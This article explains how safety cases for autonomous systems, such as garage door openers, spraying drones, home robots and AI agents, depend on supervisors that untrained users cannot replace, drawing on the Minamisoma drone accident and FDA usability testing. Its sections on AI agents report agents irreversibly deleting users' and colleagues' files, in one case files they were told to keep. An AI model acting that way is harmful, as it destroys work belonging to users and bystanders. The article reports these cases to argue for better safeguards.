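# Safety assurance for autonomous systems deployed by users who cannot supervise them

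## What a safety case is and what the supervisor does in it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies that run hazardous equipment write safety cases to convince somebody else, usually a regulator. That equipment has mostly had trained people around it, such as control-room crews, pilots and railway signallers. Autonomous systems, which make decisions without direct human control, are now also used by people with no such training. A household may switch on a robot, or a farmer may launch a spraying drone. An office worker may give a folder of documents to an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. Any part of the safety argument that relied on a competent person standing by then needs other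 support.

In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) compared the definitions in several industries' standards and identified a shared idea, that a safety case should give a clear, complete and defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in the setting where it will run. The requirement is for acceptable safety because nobody can achieve absolute safety. The setting matters because almost anything, such as a house brick in Kelly's example, is unsafe in the wrong place.

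A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as a heavy door coming down while someone stands under it. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. A claim is a statement that the writer of the case must show to be true, either with evidence or with smaller claims beneath it. Evidence includes test results, analyses and service records, and the argument is the reasoning for why that evidence shows the claim is true. Kelly found that writers often neglect the argument. They supply hundreds of pages of failure tables and leave the reader to guess what the tables establish. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the writer has counted every safeguard, and the writer has to compare it with a level that somebody has agreed to tolerate.

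### A safety case for a garage door

An electric garage door opener is a simple machine that untrained people have used for decades, and it has killed children. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 1991) knew of 46 confirmed deaths of children aged two to 14 between March 1982 and December 1990. A mandatory federal standard followed. The Federal Register (2018) summarises its requirements, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2015) gives them in detail. The standard does not require a safety case, but its requirements could easily be arranged as one. The top claim would be that the opener is acceptably unlikely to crush or trap anyone when used in an ordinary house on a type of door that its maker has tested. Four smaller claims would support it.

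| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A closing door that meets an obstruction reverses within two seconds; as a back-up, a door that has not closed within 30 seconds reopens. | 50 cycles of operation in tests with a solid object, at the most severe force setting; ten more to test the back-up with the other protections disabled |
| A sensor, usually an electric eye, reverses the door when someone is in the way. If the sensor fails, the door closes only while a person holds the button down, or not at all. | Sensor tests; a check of the sensor that the opener runs during every closing |
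| A person can free someone under the door by detaching it from the motor. | Tests of a red handle that must release an obstructed door at a pull of 50 pounds or less |
| The protections keep working for years, and nobody goes under a moving door. | A manual that tells the owner to watch the door until it closes, keep children off the controls and test the reversal monthly |

The last claim depends on the owner, and the evidence for it is weak. A manual shows that the maker told the owner what to do, but not that the owner does it. Yet owners' care was once one of the main safeguards. In an earlier warning, the CPSC said that parents could have prevented some of the deaths by stopping children from playing with openers (some children would start the door and race it out of the garage). The standard shifted most of that burden from the owner to the machine.

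The first claim has a subtler weakness, because an opener that reverses on a block of wood may not reverse on a child. *Automatic garage door openers* (1996), a study in *Pediatrics*, tested 50 openers and found that 88% reversed on a block, but 40% failed to reverse on a child-sized mannequin lying on its back. Some of those openers may have been older than the standard, but the two tests still gave different results, so a safety case that cites the block test needs to argue that a block is a fair stand-in for a child. The researchers recommended that homeowners test with a large roll of paper towels instead.

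### From nuclear sites to AI models

British nuclear regulation formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. The Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash led to its wider use. Kelly writes that regulators then stopped relying mainly on prescriptive codes and made operators themselves show that they had thought safety through. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists rail, cars, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that now use safety cases. Many of these industries draw their cases as diagrams, most often in Goal Structuring Notation, which breaks each claim into smaller ones until it reaches the evidence.

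Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, dates from 2024. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older engineering tradition, object that much of this work starts too late in development. The work also concentrates on catastrophic risks rather than on what an agent does to one person's laptop.

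Safety cases are harder to make for AI systems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers specify an aircraft component before building it, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do after training it, and that the model's behaviour varies with the wording of a request.

### Operating domain and the SACE method

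Every safety case holds only within an operating domain, which is the set of conditions (places, weather, tasks, people, data) in which its writer claims the system is safe. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a humanoid robot used in a retirement home and in a factory. The hardware may be identical, but the hazards and the measures against them are different, so the two uses need different arguments.

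*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Osborne and colleagues, 2022), from the University of York, sets out one method for building a safety case in eight stages. Developers first define the operating domain in enough detail to capture differences that affect safety. "Walls" is too coarse for an office robot, because some sensors cannot detect a translucent wall, and "people" is too coarse for a shuttle bus, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety. Next, the developers look for hazardous scenarios, each of which combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and a decision. For example, a robot is following its planned path and keeps its speed and direction when an object lies on the path. From these scenarios the developers write a safe operating concept, which sets out how the whole system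 must behave to keep the risk acceptable. Two further stages translate those requirements into requirements for the parts of the design, and another looks for failures that the design itself introduces. The seventh stage covers what happens when the system leaves its operating domain, and the eighth gathers verification evidence from tests and simulation. Each stage ends with a ready-made argument pattern that the developers complete with their own evidence, and the completed patterns are linked to form the safety case.

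SACE covers only the work before a system goes into use. Hawkins and colleagues note that conventional systems often leave unusual situations to a human operator, while an autonomous system has to deal with them itself. SACE's seventh stage still allows the system to hand control back to a person where possible.

### What a trained supervisor contributes

Supervision means configuring a system, monitoring it while it runs and overriding it when it goes wrong. Safety engineers treat a trained supervisor much like any other safeguard that needs evidence. Fenn et al., writing on safety cases for systems in operation, list operator training as one kind of evidence. At a 2024 workshop, six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including the Health and Safety Executive and the Civil Aviation Authority, discussed what a safety case for an autonomous inspection robot should contain. *Autonomy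 and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler et al., 2025) lists the evidence they discussed, including measures against foreseeable misuse and guarantees that operators can intervene when needed. Participants also wanted safety mechanisms that account for the absence of human oversight, which are harder to provide.

Configuring means fitting the system to its site. A trained operator checks that the site lies inside the operating domain, chooses settings, aligns sensors and declines the job if the conditions are wrong. Without this work, the safety case can no longer claim that the system is working under the conditions its maker tested, and most of its other claims depend on that one. The garage door standard partly avoids the problem by testing at the most severe force setting, so a badly chosen force weakens the safety case less. It still relies on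 someone to fit the opener to a properly balanced door.

An operator monitoring a machine notices hazards it has missed, such as a person walking into its path or a task drifting away from what anyone asked for. The safety case relies on the claim that somebody will detect these hazards early enough to act. Hawkins and colleagues describe an automatic insulin pump that wrongly cuts a patient's dose, an error that could be fatal if no clinician notices the change. When owners began closing garage doors over the internet, with nobody in sight of the door, the US standard gained requirements for unattended operation, including audible and visual alarms. These alarms warn a person under the door but do not stop it, as someone watching could.

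Overriding means stopping the system or taking control of it, and it supports the claim that the system reaches a safe state when its own behaviour has become dangerous. An untrained person who overrides the system can make things worse. Hawkins and colleagues warn that an operator who misreads a system that is behaving safely may take over and put it into a less safe state. Even pulling the garage door's red handle can be dangerous, because an open door with weak springs can come down fast.

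### Home robots, agricultural drones and AI agents

Three kinds of product give these tasks to people who may be unable to do them. In each, the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the system to use, though some laws define the word differently) is only one of the people at risk. The people who bear a risk are often not the ones who judge it acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues make this point about cars, where engineers decide which risks are acceptable for passengers and other road users.

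Householders deploy home robots, from vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers to humanoids for general chores. These robots navigate, avoid obstacles and return to their chargers unaided. Children, guests and elderly relatives share the space without having chosen the product, and some are more easily injured than others. In a SACE example, a robot that fails to detect someone in its path might bruise an adult but break a small child's bones, and a wet floor can make the collision worse by making the brakes less effective.

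Farmers and the contractors who spray for them use agricultural drones. Once it has a field boundary, a drone can fly the route, hold its height and spray. One of the workshop's case studies covers a similar system, a firefighting drone that patrols set points, finds a fire and sprays it without human intervention, then returns or lands when its battery runs low. A spraying drone can strike someone, and its chemicals can drift onto farm workers, neighbours or people on a footpath. Wind is an obvious limit to the operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a drone able to fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might be limited to 12 km/h to allow for imperfect sensing.

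AI agents need no special equipment, so almost anyone with a computer can deploy one. They read and change files, run commands and send messages, and the direct harm is usually to data, money or privacy. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Other people can lose as much as the user does. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly erased months of work belonging to the whole production, including people who may have had no say in using the agent.

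### Why a user cannot supervise

Users often cannot supervise a system because they lack knowledge, which is the familiar reason. They cannot tell a safe state from a dangerous one, or they can but do not know what to do. Skill in other fields does not help, since a law professor may not know which file operations are reversible. Training can fix this, at least in principle, but it does much less for users who lack time or attention, or who cannot reach the controls. Both of those problems affect experts too.

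The clearest case of lack of time involves a software developer who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to copy some files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), ten of 11 jobs went well. In the last, the test area held 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the working files. While clearing up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 files that it should have kept, along with the stored history that might have restored them. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this took just over 100 seconds, which is more than 400 files a second. Commenters blamed the developer, with some justification, for neglecting basic precautions, but nobody can read and veto deletions at that speed. People are also less likely to watch a job closely after the previous ten have gone well.

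The same limit applies to slower systems. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that a driver took around 35 seconds to steady the steering after taking over from an automated car. They add that people are generally bad at monitoring because it is dull. The *Pediatrics* study describes an adult who started closing a garage door and left before it had finished.

Lack of access means that the person who ought to intervene cannot reach the controls. A satellite's ground crew may be highly trained and alert, but they can lose contact for long periods during an eclipse, when the satellite must manage its own failures. The garage door's release handle hangs about six feet above the floor, beyond the reach of a child under the door. With AI, the control out of reach can be the choice of model. Many applications run on a model that another company maintains. Lee and colleagues point out that this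 model may change without notice, so even an engineer who tested an agent carefully may later be running something different.

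## Finding where the argument relies on the user

A maker who wants to sell an autonomous system to untrained users has to find out how much of the system's safety case depends on trained ones. Engineers seldom record this dependence in one place. Some of it is in the manual, such as advice to back up files before starting an AI agent. Some is in the hazard analysis, where someone has rated a failure as harmless because the operator would notice it. The first task is therefore to list every sentence in the hazard analysis, manual and training material that depends on the user knowing, noticing or doing something.

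Koopman (2025), an autonomous vehicle safety engineer, holds that a safety case for an autonomous system is incomplete until it covers who or what prevents misuse, and who or what copes when the system leaves its intended environment. If the user is responsible for either, the safety case contains a claim about the user, even if nobody has written it down.

### The audit step by step

1. Mark every instruction, warning and assumption that involves a person. Commands such as "keep 20 metres away" are easy to spot. Sentences with nobody in them are easier to miss. "The area must be clear before take-off" means that someone has to clear it.
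2. Take each hazard in turn and ask what happens if the user does nothing, acts too late or does the wrong thing. This finds reliance that nobody wrote down. It should cover use errors, which are actions or omissions that lead to a result neither the maker intended nor the user expected. It should also cover foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour.
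3. Rewrite each item as a claim that could turn out to be false. The claim should state who has to act, what they have to do, how quickly and how reliably.
4. Remove the credit for the person and work out the risk again. Credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case attributes to a safeguard, including a person. If the risk is still acceptable, the instruction is useful advice and the safety case does not depend on it.
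5. Where the risk is no longer acceptable, change the product or narrow its operating domain so that the claim is unnecessary, or test the claim on people like the future buyers.
6. Count whatever is left as residual risk.

A real manual shows how much there is to find. The Japan Agricultural Aviation Association's 2026 safety manual for spraying drones includes a checklist of 18 items to go through before work starts. Every item relies on the operator or the navigator, an assistant who watches the far side of the field. They have to check the wind, the batteries, nearby beehives, the radio link and their own health, among other things. All of this is sensible advice. Three of the manual's instructions look like this after the third step:

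| Instruction | Claim behind it | How to remove or test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at least 20 m from the drone during take-off, flight and landing. | Everyone at the field knows the distance and keeps to it, including helpers who have never seen the manual. | Make the drone stop its rotors when a person comes close, or watch what helpers do after an ordinary briefing. |
| Do not spray if the wind exceeds 3 m/s at 1.5 m above the ground. | The operator measures the wind at that height and stops if it rises, even with the job half done. | Fit a wind sensor that stops the spraying, or compare wind records with what operators did. |
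| Make practice flights before the season to recover the feel of the controls. | An operator who has not flown for months can land and stop the drone correctly on the first working flight. | Design controls that need no such feel, or test operators after a long gap. |

The claims are much harder to accept than the instructions. Nobody would object to advising users to take practice flights, but a maker might hesitate to sign a statement that its customers land correctly after months without using the controls.

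Claims about monitoring need particular care, because they involve the machine as well as the person. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, break down the claim that a safety driver makes a test car safe. The driver has to be alert enough to respond in time, the response has to deal with the failure, and the car has to fail in ways that a person can realistically supervise. The rate of failures that nobody corrects is roughly

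*uncorrected failures per hour = system failures per hour × share of failures that the supervisor misses*

Koopman and Osyk point out that supervising gets harder as failures become rarer, so the supervisor's miss rate can't be treated as a constant. Suppose that a system fails ten times in 1,000 hours and its supervisor misses one failure in ten, so one failure gets through. An improved version fails only twice in 1,000 hours, but the supervisor has grown used to it working and misses half of the failures, so one still gets through. Anyone who used the old miss rate in the new safety case would calculate that only one failure gets through every 5,000 hours.

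### How ISO 26262 gives credit to a driver

The car industry gives credit to people openly and on a fixed scale. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has engineers rate each hazard for severity, for exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard matters) and for controllability (how well people can avoid the harm). The three ratings determine an integrity level from A to D. Level D demands the most rigorous design and testing. Below level A, ordinary quality management is enough. These rows come from the full grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*:

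| Hazard | Easily controllable (C1) | Normally controllable (C2) | Difficult or impossible to control (C3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest severity, highest exposure | B | C | D |
| Highest severity, exposure one step lower | A | B | C |
| Highest severity, exposure two steps lower | No level | A | B |
| Lowest severity, highest exposure | No level | A | B |

A competent driver can therefore lower the requirement for a part by two levels. The effect is easier to overlook at the bottom of the scale, where a competent driver can remove the requirement entirely. Of the 12 combinations of severity and exposure, nine need no integrity level if drivers can easily control the hazard, but six of those nine need one if drivers mostly cannot. The original engineers may have had no reason to examine these hazards closely, so an audit that looks only at parts with an integrity level will miss them.

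The ratings involve a good deal of judgement. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard's definition of C2, that at least 90% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, and notes that engineers have to make many assumptions to apply such definitions. The 90% refers to people in traffic, most of whom have passed a driving test. A maker of home robots who borrowed the scale would need a percentage for householders, and might have no data. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) concludes that even for cars, engineers need to re-examine controllability once a person and a machine share the driving.

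Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, describe recurring faults in the many safety cases they had seen, mainly for autonomous ground vehicles. One of these, the "implicit controllability pitfall", arises when a company adds self-driving equipment to an ordinary vehicle and cites the vehicle's existing conformity with ISO 26262, which depended on a driver who could handle breakdowns. The self-driving equipment now has to handle those breakdowns, but its makers may never have seen the analysis that lists them.

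Some of these driver interventions are easy to forget because people manage them without instructions. Drivers press harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, keep control after a tyre bursts, and find a way to the roadside after debris smashes the windscreen. One example from Koopman and colleagues is a driver who stops the car by starlight after its lights fail at speed. A self-driving system that relies on cameras may be unable to do the same.

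The best remedy is to obtain or reconstruct the vehicle maker's list of controllability assumptions. If neither is possible, Koopman and colleagues recommend two other methods and advise prudent teams to use both. Engineers can analyse the vehicle part by part, listing how each component may fail and whether the automation could respond safely. They can also collect defects that have already occurred in comparable vehicles, such as uncommanded acceleration or a drivetrain that reports the wrong direction of travel, and assume that each could happen again. For every driver intervention they find, they must show that the automation can do the same job or argue for safety in another way, such as by building the part to the higher integrity level it would have needed without a driver.

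Software has inherited assumptions too. Many file-deletion commands erase data immediately and permanently, which is tolerable when a person types them one at a time and can stop after the first mistake. A developer who gives those commands to an AI agent still relies on a careful person typing them, even though the agent now issues them.

### The Minamisoma spraying accident

On 21 June 2024, a drone that had been spraying herbicide on a rice paddy in Minamisoma, in north-eastern Japan, badly injured an assistant just after landing. The Japan Transport Safety Board's report (2025) uses the flight log to reconstruct the accident to a tenth of a second, and shows what happened to each safeguard that relied on people.

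The drone was a six-rotor Eams Robotics machine, about two metres across, with a maximum take-off weight of 28.5 kg. The operator was 65 and had flown for about four hours in total. Apart from flights that day and the day before, the operator had not flown for ten months. The assistant was 63, had never flown a drone and was watching the battery level on a tablet.

The operator sprayed in a semi-automatic mode. They marked the two ends of a first line across the field, and the drone then sprayed along it by itself. At the end of each line, the operator nudged the right-hand stick to one side to move the drone 4 m across to the next. The software ignored sideways movements smaller than about 5% of the stick's range to screen out accidental touches. The same stick also controlled height, so the operator pulled it down to land.

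When the battery fell below 30%, the operator landed the drone without first switching to the ordinary manual mode. The drone switches off its motors after sensing for one full second that it is on the ground with its motors near minimum power. The operator let the stick return to the centre after 0.8 seconds, so the motors kept running and began to speed up. The operator pulled the stick down again and moved it 8.6% to the left in doing so. This registered as a command to move to the next spraying line, and the drone tried to move 4 m left while one of its skids was still on the ground. It tipped to about 55 degrees and broke a propeller. The operator then pushed the stick fully up, possibly in an instinctive attempt to regain control, and the drone slid away at up to 5.6 m/s. Five or six seconds after the sideways command, its propellers struck the assistant, who was standing about 9 m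 from the landing point. The assistant suffered open fractures of four fingers and a severed nerve.

| Safeguard | What it assumed of the people | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode for landing | The operator switches modes before every landing. | The operator forgot, having remembered on all five earlier flights at this paddy. |
| Automatic motor stop after landing | The operator holds the stick down until the motors stop, which can take about 10 seconds. | The operator let go too early. |
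| 5% threshold for sideways movement | The operator can pull the stick down in a hurry and keep it almost straight. | The stick went 8.6% to the left. |
| Emergency stop switch | The operator recognises an emergency and holds the switch for three seconds. | The operator knew of the switch but did not use it, because the drone had already landed. |
| 20 m distance | The operator and assistants know the distance and keep it. | The assistant stood about 9 m away. The operator had warned against going too close but had given no figure. |
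| Training by the maker | The operator retains the skills between seasons. | After ten months without flying, the operator was partly feeling the way. |
| Flight approval from the ministry | Applicants correctly confirm that each pilot has at least 10 hours' experience. | The application confirmed it, but the operator probably had between two and seven hours. |

The first four of the seven safeguards all depended on one out-of-practice person during the same few seconds. If four independent safeguards each failed one time in ten, all four would fail together once in 10,000 landings. These four were not independent, because an operator rusty enough to forget the mode is also more likely to let go of the stick early and to hesitate over the emergency switch. The audit should therefore record which person each claim relies on, and a safety case should not multiply the probabilities of claims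 that rely on the same person.

The flight log also showed that the operator had landed manually on four of the five earlier flights at that paddy, and on three of those had released the stick before the motors stopped. This caused no accidents because the drone was in manual mode and had no next line to move to. A safety case that counted use errors rather than accidents would have shown that the landing procedure was failing most of the time.

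The board concluded that the operator should have used the emergency stop as soon as the drone moved unexpectedly. That would have been right but might not have been enough. A 2026 flight manual by Japan's transport ministry, written for certain spraying flights, assumes that a person needs two seconds to react to a loss of control and a computer program needs half a second. At 15 km/h, a drone travels about 6 m further in the extra second and a half, so the manual's keep-out strip for a drone under 25 kg flying at a height of 2 m is 11 m wide under manual control and 5 m under program control. By the same assumption, the Minamisoma operator would have spent two seconds reacting and three holding down the switch, so the motors would have stopped about five seconds after the sideways command, roughly when the propellers reached the assistant. An operator who reacted to the rising motor noise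 would have had up to two seconds more. The emergency stop therefore deserves some credit in a safety argument, but much less than its presence on the controller suggests.

Only one of the drone's protections did not require anyone to act at the time. Crash detection was designed to stop the motors once the drone's actual tilt had differed severely from its intended tilt for two continuous seconds. It stopped them two to three seconds after the propellers had hit the assistant.

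### The redesign

According to the board's report, Eams Robotics decided in March 2025 to make two changes to this model and one other model. The drone now moves to the next spraying line only when the operator pushes the stick at least about 90% of the way to the side. In semi-automatic mode, the stick also no longer moves the drone forwards or backwards once the operator has marked the two ends of the first line, so an operator who has forgotten to switch modes should notice that the drone does not respond as expected.

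The new threshold almost removes one claim about operators from the safety case. They no longer have to keep the stick within 5% of straight, and a slip like the one at Minamisoma falls far short of 90%. The second change still relies on the operator, but noticing that a drone will not move is easier than remembering a step. The safety case also still relies on the operator not to let go of the stick early, since neither change stops the motors from speeding up in that case. Neither change prevents the sideways move while the drone is on the ground, which the board had identified as a possible factor. Blocking that move on the ground looks feasible, since the drone already measures its height.

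The board called on the maker to adopt "error-proof" design, which prevents people from making the error. It also wanted measures to limit the harm when errors happen anyway, such as collision avoidance and safer rotating parts. The company that flew the drone now trains its pilots regularly, teaches assistants about safe distances and has the person watching the battery stand behind the operator. These precautions are worthwhile, but they add new claims about what people will do, and those claims need their own evidence.

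### How much credit training and permits deserve

The approval for the Minamisoma flights shows why a permit may add little to a safety case. The ministry's condition of 10 hours' flying was reasonable, but applicants themselves confirm that they meet the conditions and attach supporting material. The form marked the operator as suitable. The operator later recalled only vaguely being told about the 10 hours during training. By the date of the accident, the operator had flown between four and ten hours in total, and so may never have met the condition. A safety case that gave credit for 10 hours' experience would have relied on the applicant's own confirmation.

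Accident statistics are another possible guide to whether training works. According to a leaflet by Japan's transport ministry, about 80% of drone accidents in fiscal 2023 (April 2023 to March 2024) involved pesticide spraying. The agricultural aviation association gives the underlying numbers as 51 of 67 accidents, or 76%. The share falls to 56 of 88, or 64%, if "serious incidents", which include minor injuries and loss of control, are also counted. For fiscal 2024, an agriculture ministry leaflet gives a share of about 70%.

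These shares cannot show whether spraying is unusually dangerous, because nobody has published the flight hours. If spraying accounted for 80% of all drone flight hours in Japan, it would be exactly as dangerous per hour as everything else. The number of flight permit applications is no substitute for hours, since the Minamisoma approval alone covered almost a year of flying. The area sprayed is a slightly better measure. Unmanned helicopters, an older type of spraying aircraft, had 27 of the accidents and covered 811,391 hectares, or about 3.3 accidents per 100,000 hectares. Multi-rotor drones had 23 and covered more than a million hectares, or at most 2.3 per 100,000. This comparison is still rough, because the machines differ in speed and in the fields they suit.

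The figures are even less informative about training, because they do not separate well-trained pilots from poorly trained ones. They also combine very different events. Many of the accidents were collisions with wires, poles and road signs, and damage to someone else's property counts even if it is as minor as a cracked roof tile. Detailed reconstructions are also scarce. The Japan Transport Safety Board's 2026 annual report lists no new investigation of a drone accident in 2025. A maker that wanted to use accident records to justify credit for training would need accident rates per flight hour for pilots with and without the training, flying similar machines over similar fields.

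There is still a good case for training. The Minamisoma operator had learned to change modes before landing and did so on five flights out of six. Training also covers work that the machine may be unable to do. The agriculture ministry warns that thin service lines to houses and the stay wires of utility poles are easy to miss against the background, and asks the operator and assistant to walk the site together beforehand. A person who knows what to look for can find these wires before the flight. The ministry also attributes some accidents to operators who were unused to the controls or could not cope when the drone moved unexpectedly. More practice might well have prevented these accidents. The assistant at Minamisoma might have stood further back if taught the 20 m rule and the reason for it.

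Other countries require more than Japan did at the time. The board notes that for drones above 25 kg, Canada requires an online exam and a flight review, and Australia requires theory and practical tests. The United States grants exemptions case by case and can attach training conditions to them. Japan's rules for these drones were not particularly stricter than those for lighter ones, and the board saw this as part of the background to the accident.

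Since March 2026, a notice by Japan's transport ministry (2026) has allowed spraying without flight approval if the drone has passed certification and the pilot holds a licence, with an extension for drones of 25 kg or more. The pilot must also practise regularly, to a standard that includes five steady figures of eight in a row, and must have made at least five practice sprays with a harmless liquid such as water. The drone must have a geofence, which keeps it inside a set area, or a similar function, and a fail-safe such as automatic landing. This route deserves more credit than the 10-hour condition because an examiner has tested the pilot and some of the protection is built into the drone. The regular practice is still up to the pilot, though, and a lapse in practice was one of the problems at Minamisoma. Under the ministry's flight manual for this route, assistants need to understand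 the drone only for flights at night or out of the operator's sight, so this requirement would not have applied to the Minamisoma accident, which happened in daylight and in plain view.

On this evidence, a safety case should give training the most credit for decisions made before take-off, when people have time to consider the site, the weather and where everybody will stand. It should give much less credit for reactions within a few seconds, especially after months without practice. It should give a permit credit only for the conditions that someone other than the applicant has checked. Buyers of home robots and users of AI agents usually have neither training nor a permit, so the safety case for those products should give users no credit unless [tests on untrained users](#) support it.

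Japanese policy already has a version of that rule for fully automatic drones. According to a 2025 question-and-answer document by the transport and agriculture ministries, an operator must be able to step in during an emergency unless the maker can prove that the design needs no intervention and is reliable enough. A product whose users cannot step in could therefore qualify only under the exception.

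## Testing what untrained users do

A maker that wants to count a user's action as a safety measure, such as noticing a fault or pressing a stop button, has to watch people like the future buyers try to do it. The engineers who built the product are poor substitutes because they already know which warning matters and where the button is. Makers of medical devices for home use have the most developed method. A dialysis machine can do serious harm at home with no nurse present, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that makers show that patients and relatives can use such devices safely. The last stage of testing is human-factors validation, in which representative users carry out the dangerous tasks with the finished product while observers record what they do.

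The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) sets out the method in detail. The agency issued the current version, under the same title, in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports new definitions but no fundamental change to what the agency expects of validation. Research Collective, another consultancy that advises device makers, also found the process largely unchanged. A companion guidance, issued in May 2026, covers how much of this work a maker should send to the agency. Agency staff explain that it does not affect how makers should test in the transcript of a July town hall, the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). None of this binds companies that sell robots or AI agents, but they could borrow nearly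 all of it.

### The procedure step by step

**Defining user groups.** The FDA treats two groups of users as distinct if they are likely to handle the device differently or do different tasks with it, as with adults and children, or professionals and lay people. Its 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each group. For an AI agent that works on people's files, people who write software might be one group and people who don't might be another. If the maker pooled their results, the programmers' successes could hide the other group's errors.

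A **critical task** is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or skips it. The FDA advises makers to choose these tasks by the severity of the harm rather than its likelihood, because the likelihood of a use error is very hard to estimate and many errors are found only by watching people use the product. Rare but dangerous tasks therefore count as critical, as do settings that the user has to choose. Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022) tested one such setting in *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*. They randomly assigned 90 adults to defibrillators with three ways of switching to a mode for children: changing the electrodes, using a special key or pressing a button.

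**Test participants should resemble the buyers.** They should cover the buyers' range of age, education, literacy, eyesight and dexterity. Diabetes can damage sight and nerves, so a test of a glucose meter should include people with such damage. The maker's employees should almost never take part.

Test participants should get only the training and help that buyers will get. If most buyers will receive little or no training, participants should receive none. The manual should be available, but nobody should tell them to read it. They may phone a helpline if buyers will have one, as long as the person answering is in another room and doesn't guide them through the test. Testers should not ask participants to think aloud, since people don't do that at home. Where buyers do get training, the test should come some time afterwards, because skills fade. The FDA accepts a gap of an hour for some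 devices and suggests a day or more for others. A maker of spraying drones would need a far longer gap, since the operator in the Minamisoma accident had not flown for ten months before the week of the accident.

**Testers record use errors and close calls.** In a close call, someone makes an error or gets into difficulty but recovers before any harm occurs. Testers also note repeated attempts and visible confusion. They cannot rely on participants' accounts, because some people make several errors, notice none of them and have no complaints. Some critical tasks depend on knowledge that testers can't observe, so they ask open questions about it. For example, they might ask a participant which folders an AI agent is able to delete.

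The tester interviews each participant about every error to find its cause. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three people start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. The interviews show that the options on the screen confused them, as well as two people who got the step right. Without the interviews, the maker might have blamed the errors on three careless people. People also make errors without being confused. In another example, several people who have read the warning and know the risk still skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger, explaining that "that's just not how I do it".

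**Redesign and retest.** The best remedy is a design that makes the error impossible, such as connectors that fit only the right part. The next best is a protective measure such as an interlock, followed by instructions and training. After a failed test, a maker can't rely on a clearer manual or more training unless new test data show that the change works. It also can't leave a fixable flaw for the next version. The retest may be limited to the parts of the product that changed, but it must check for new errors as well as the old one. In the case of the wipe, the FDA accepts the remaining risk because a better design would be unlikely to help and the meter's benefits outweigh the danger of infection, but a maker could not use that argument for an error that might kill a child.

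The wipe example is close to foreseeable misuse, which tests like these are not well suited to finding because participants do tasks the maker chose, with an observer present. Someone who would leave a lawn mower running while children play in the garden is unlikely to do so in front of a researcher. Trials in people's homes get closer to ordinary behaviour, and the FDA recommends testing in real use where a simulation is not good enough. It also warns against relying only on users' reports from home, which can be incomplete or wrong.

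### What a test without errors proves

Suppose that each user has the same probability *p* of making a particular error. The probability that *n* users all avoid it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

| Users tested, none of whom makes the error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that the test reveals an error with a 5% rate | Chance that it reveals an error with a 1% rate |
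|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18% | 54% | 14% |
| 29 | 10% | 77% | 25% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | 1% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Therefore, even if none of 15 test users makes a particular error, almost one buyer in five might still make it. An error that one buyer in 20 would make has only a 54% chance of appearing in a test of that size. To support the claim that at least 90% of users can avoid a hazard, as in ISO 26262's "normally controllable" rating, a maker would need to test 29 users without an error. A single error among 59 users raises the upper bound on the error rate from 5% to about 8%.

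These figures assume that the users are a random sample of the buyers. If the maker tested students and sells to pensioners, the bound applies only to students. The figures also assume that one person's result does not affect another's. Ten attempts by one person do not count as ten people.

To support its choice of 15 participants, the FDA cites a study by Faulkner (2003), who watched 60 people use a piece of software and then drew groups of different sizes from the results. Groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the problems that the full 60 had run into, and never less than 90%. An error that one person in 100 makes would have had only a 45% chance of appearing among the 60, so the study provides little evidence about rare errors. The agency acknowledges this limit, describing validation as mainly qualitative and setting no numerical pass mark.

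Small tests are still good at finding common errors and their causes, which is what a designer most needs to know. They can also refute a claim with far fewer participants than it would take to confirm one. If 90% of users could manage a step, five or more failures among 15 people would occur in only about one test in 80. A maker who sees five failures can therefore drop the claim and change the product without running a larger study, but would need one to put a number on the user's reliability in a safety case.

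### Defibrillators and the people who pick them up

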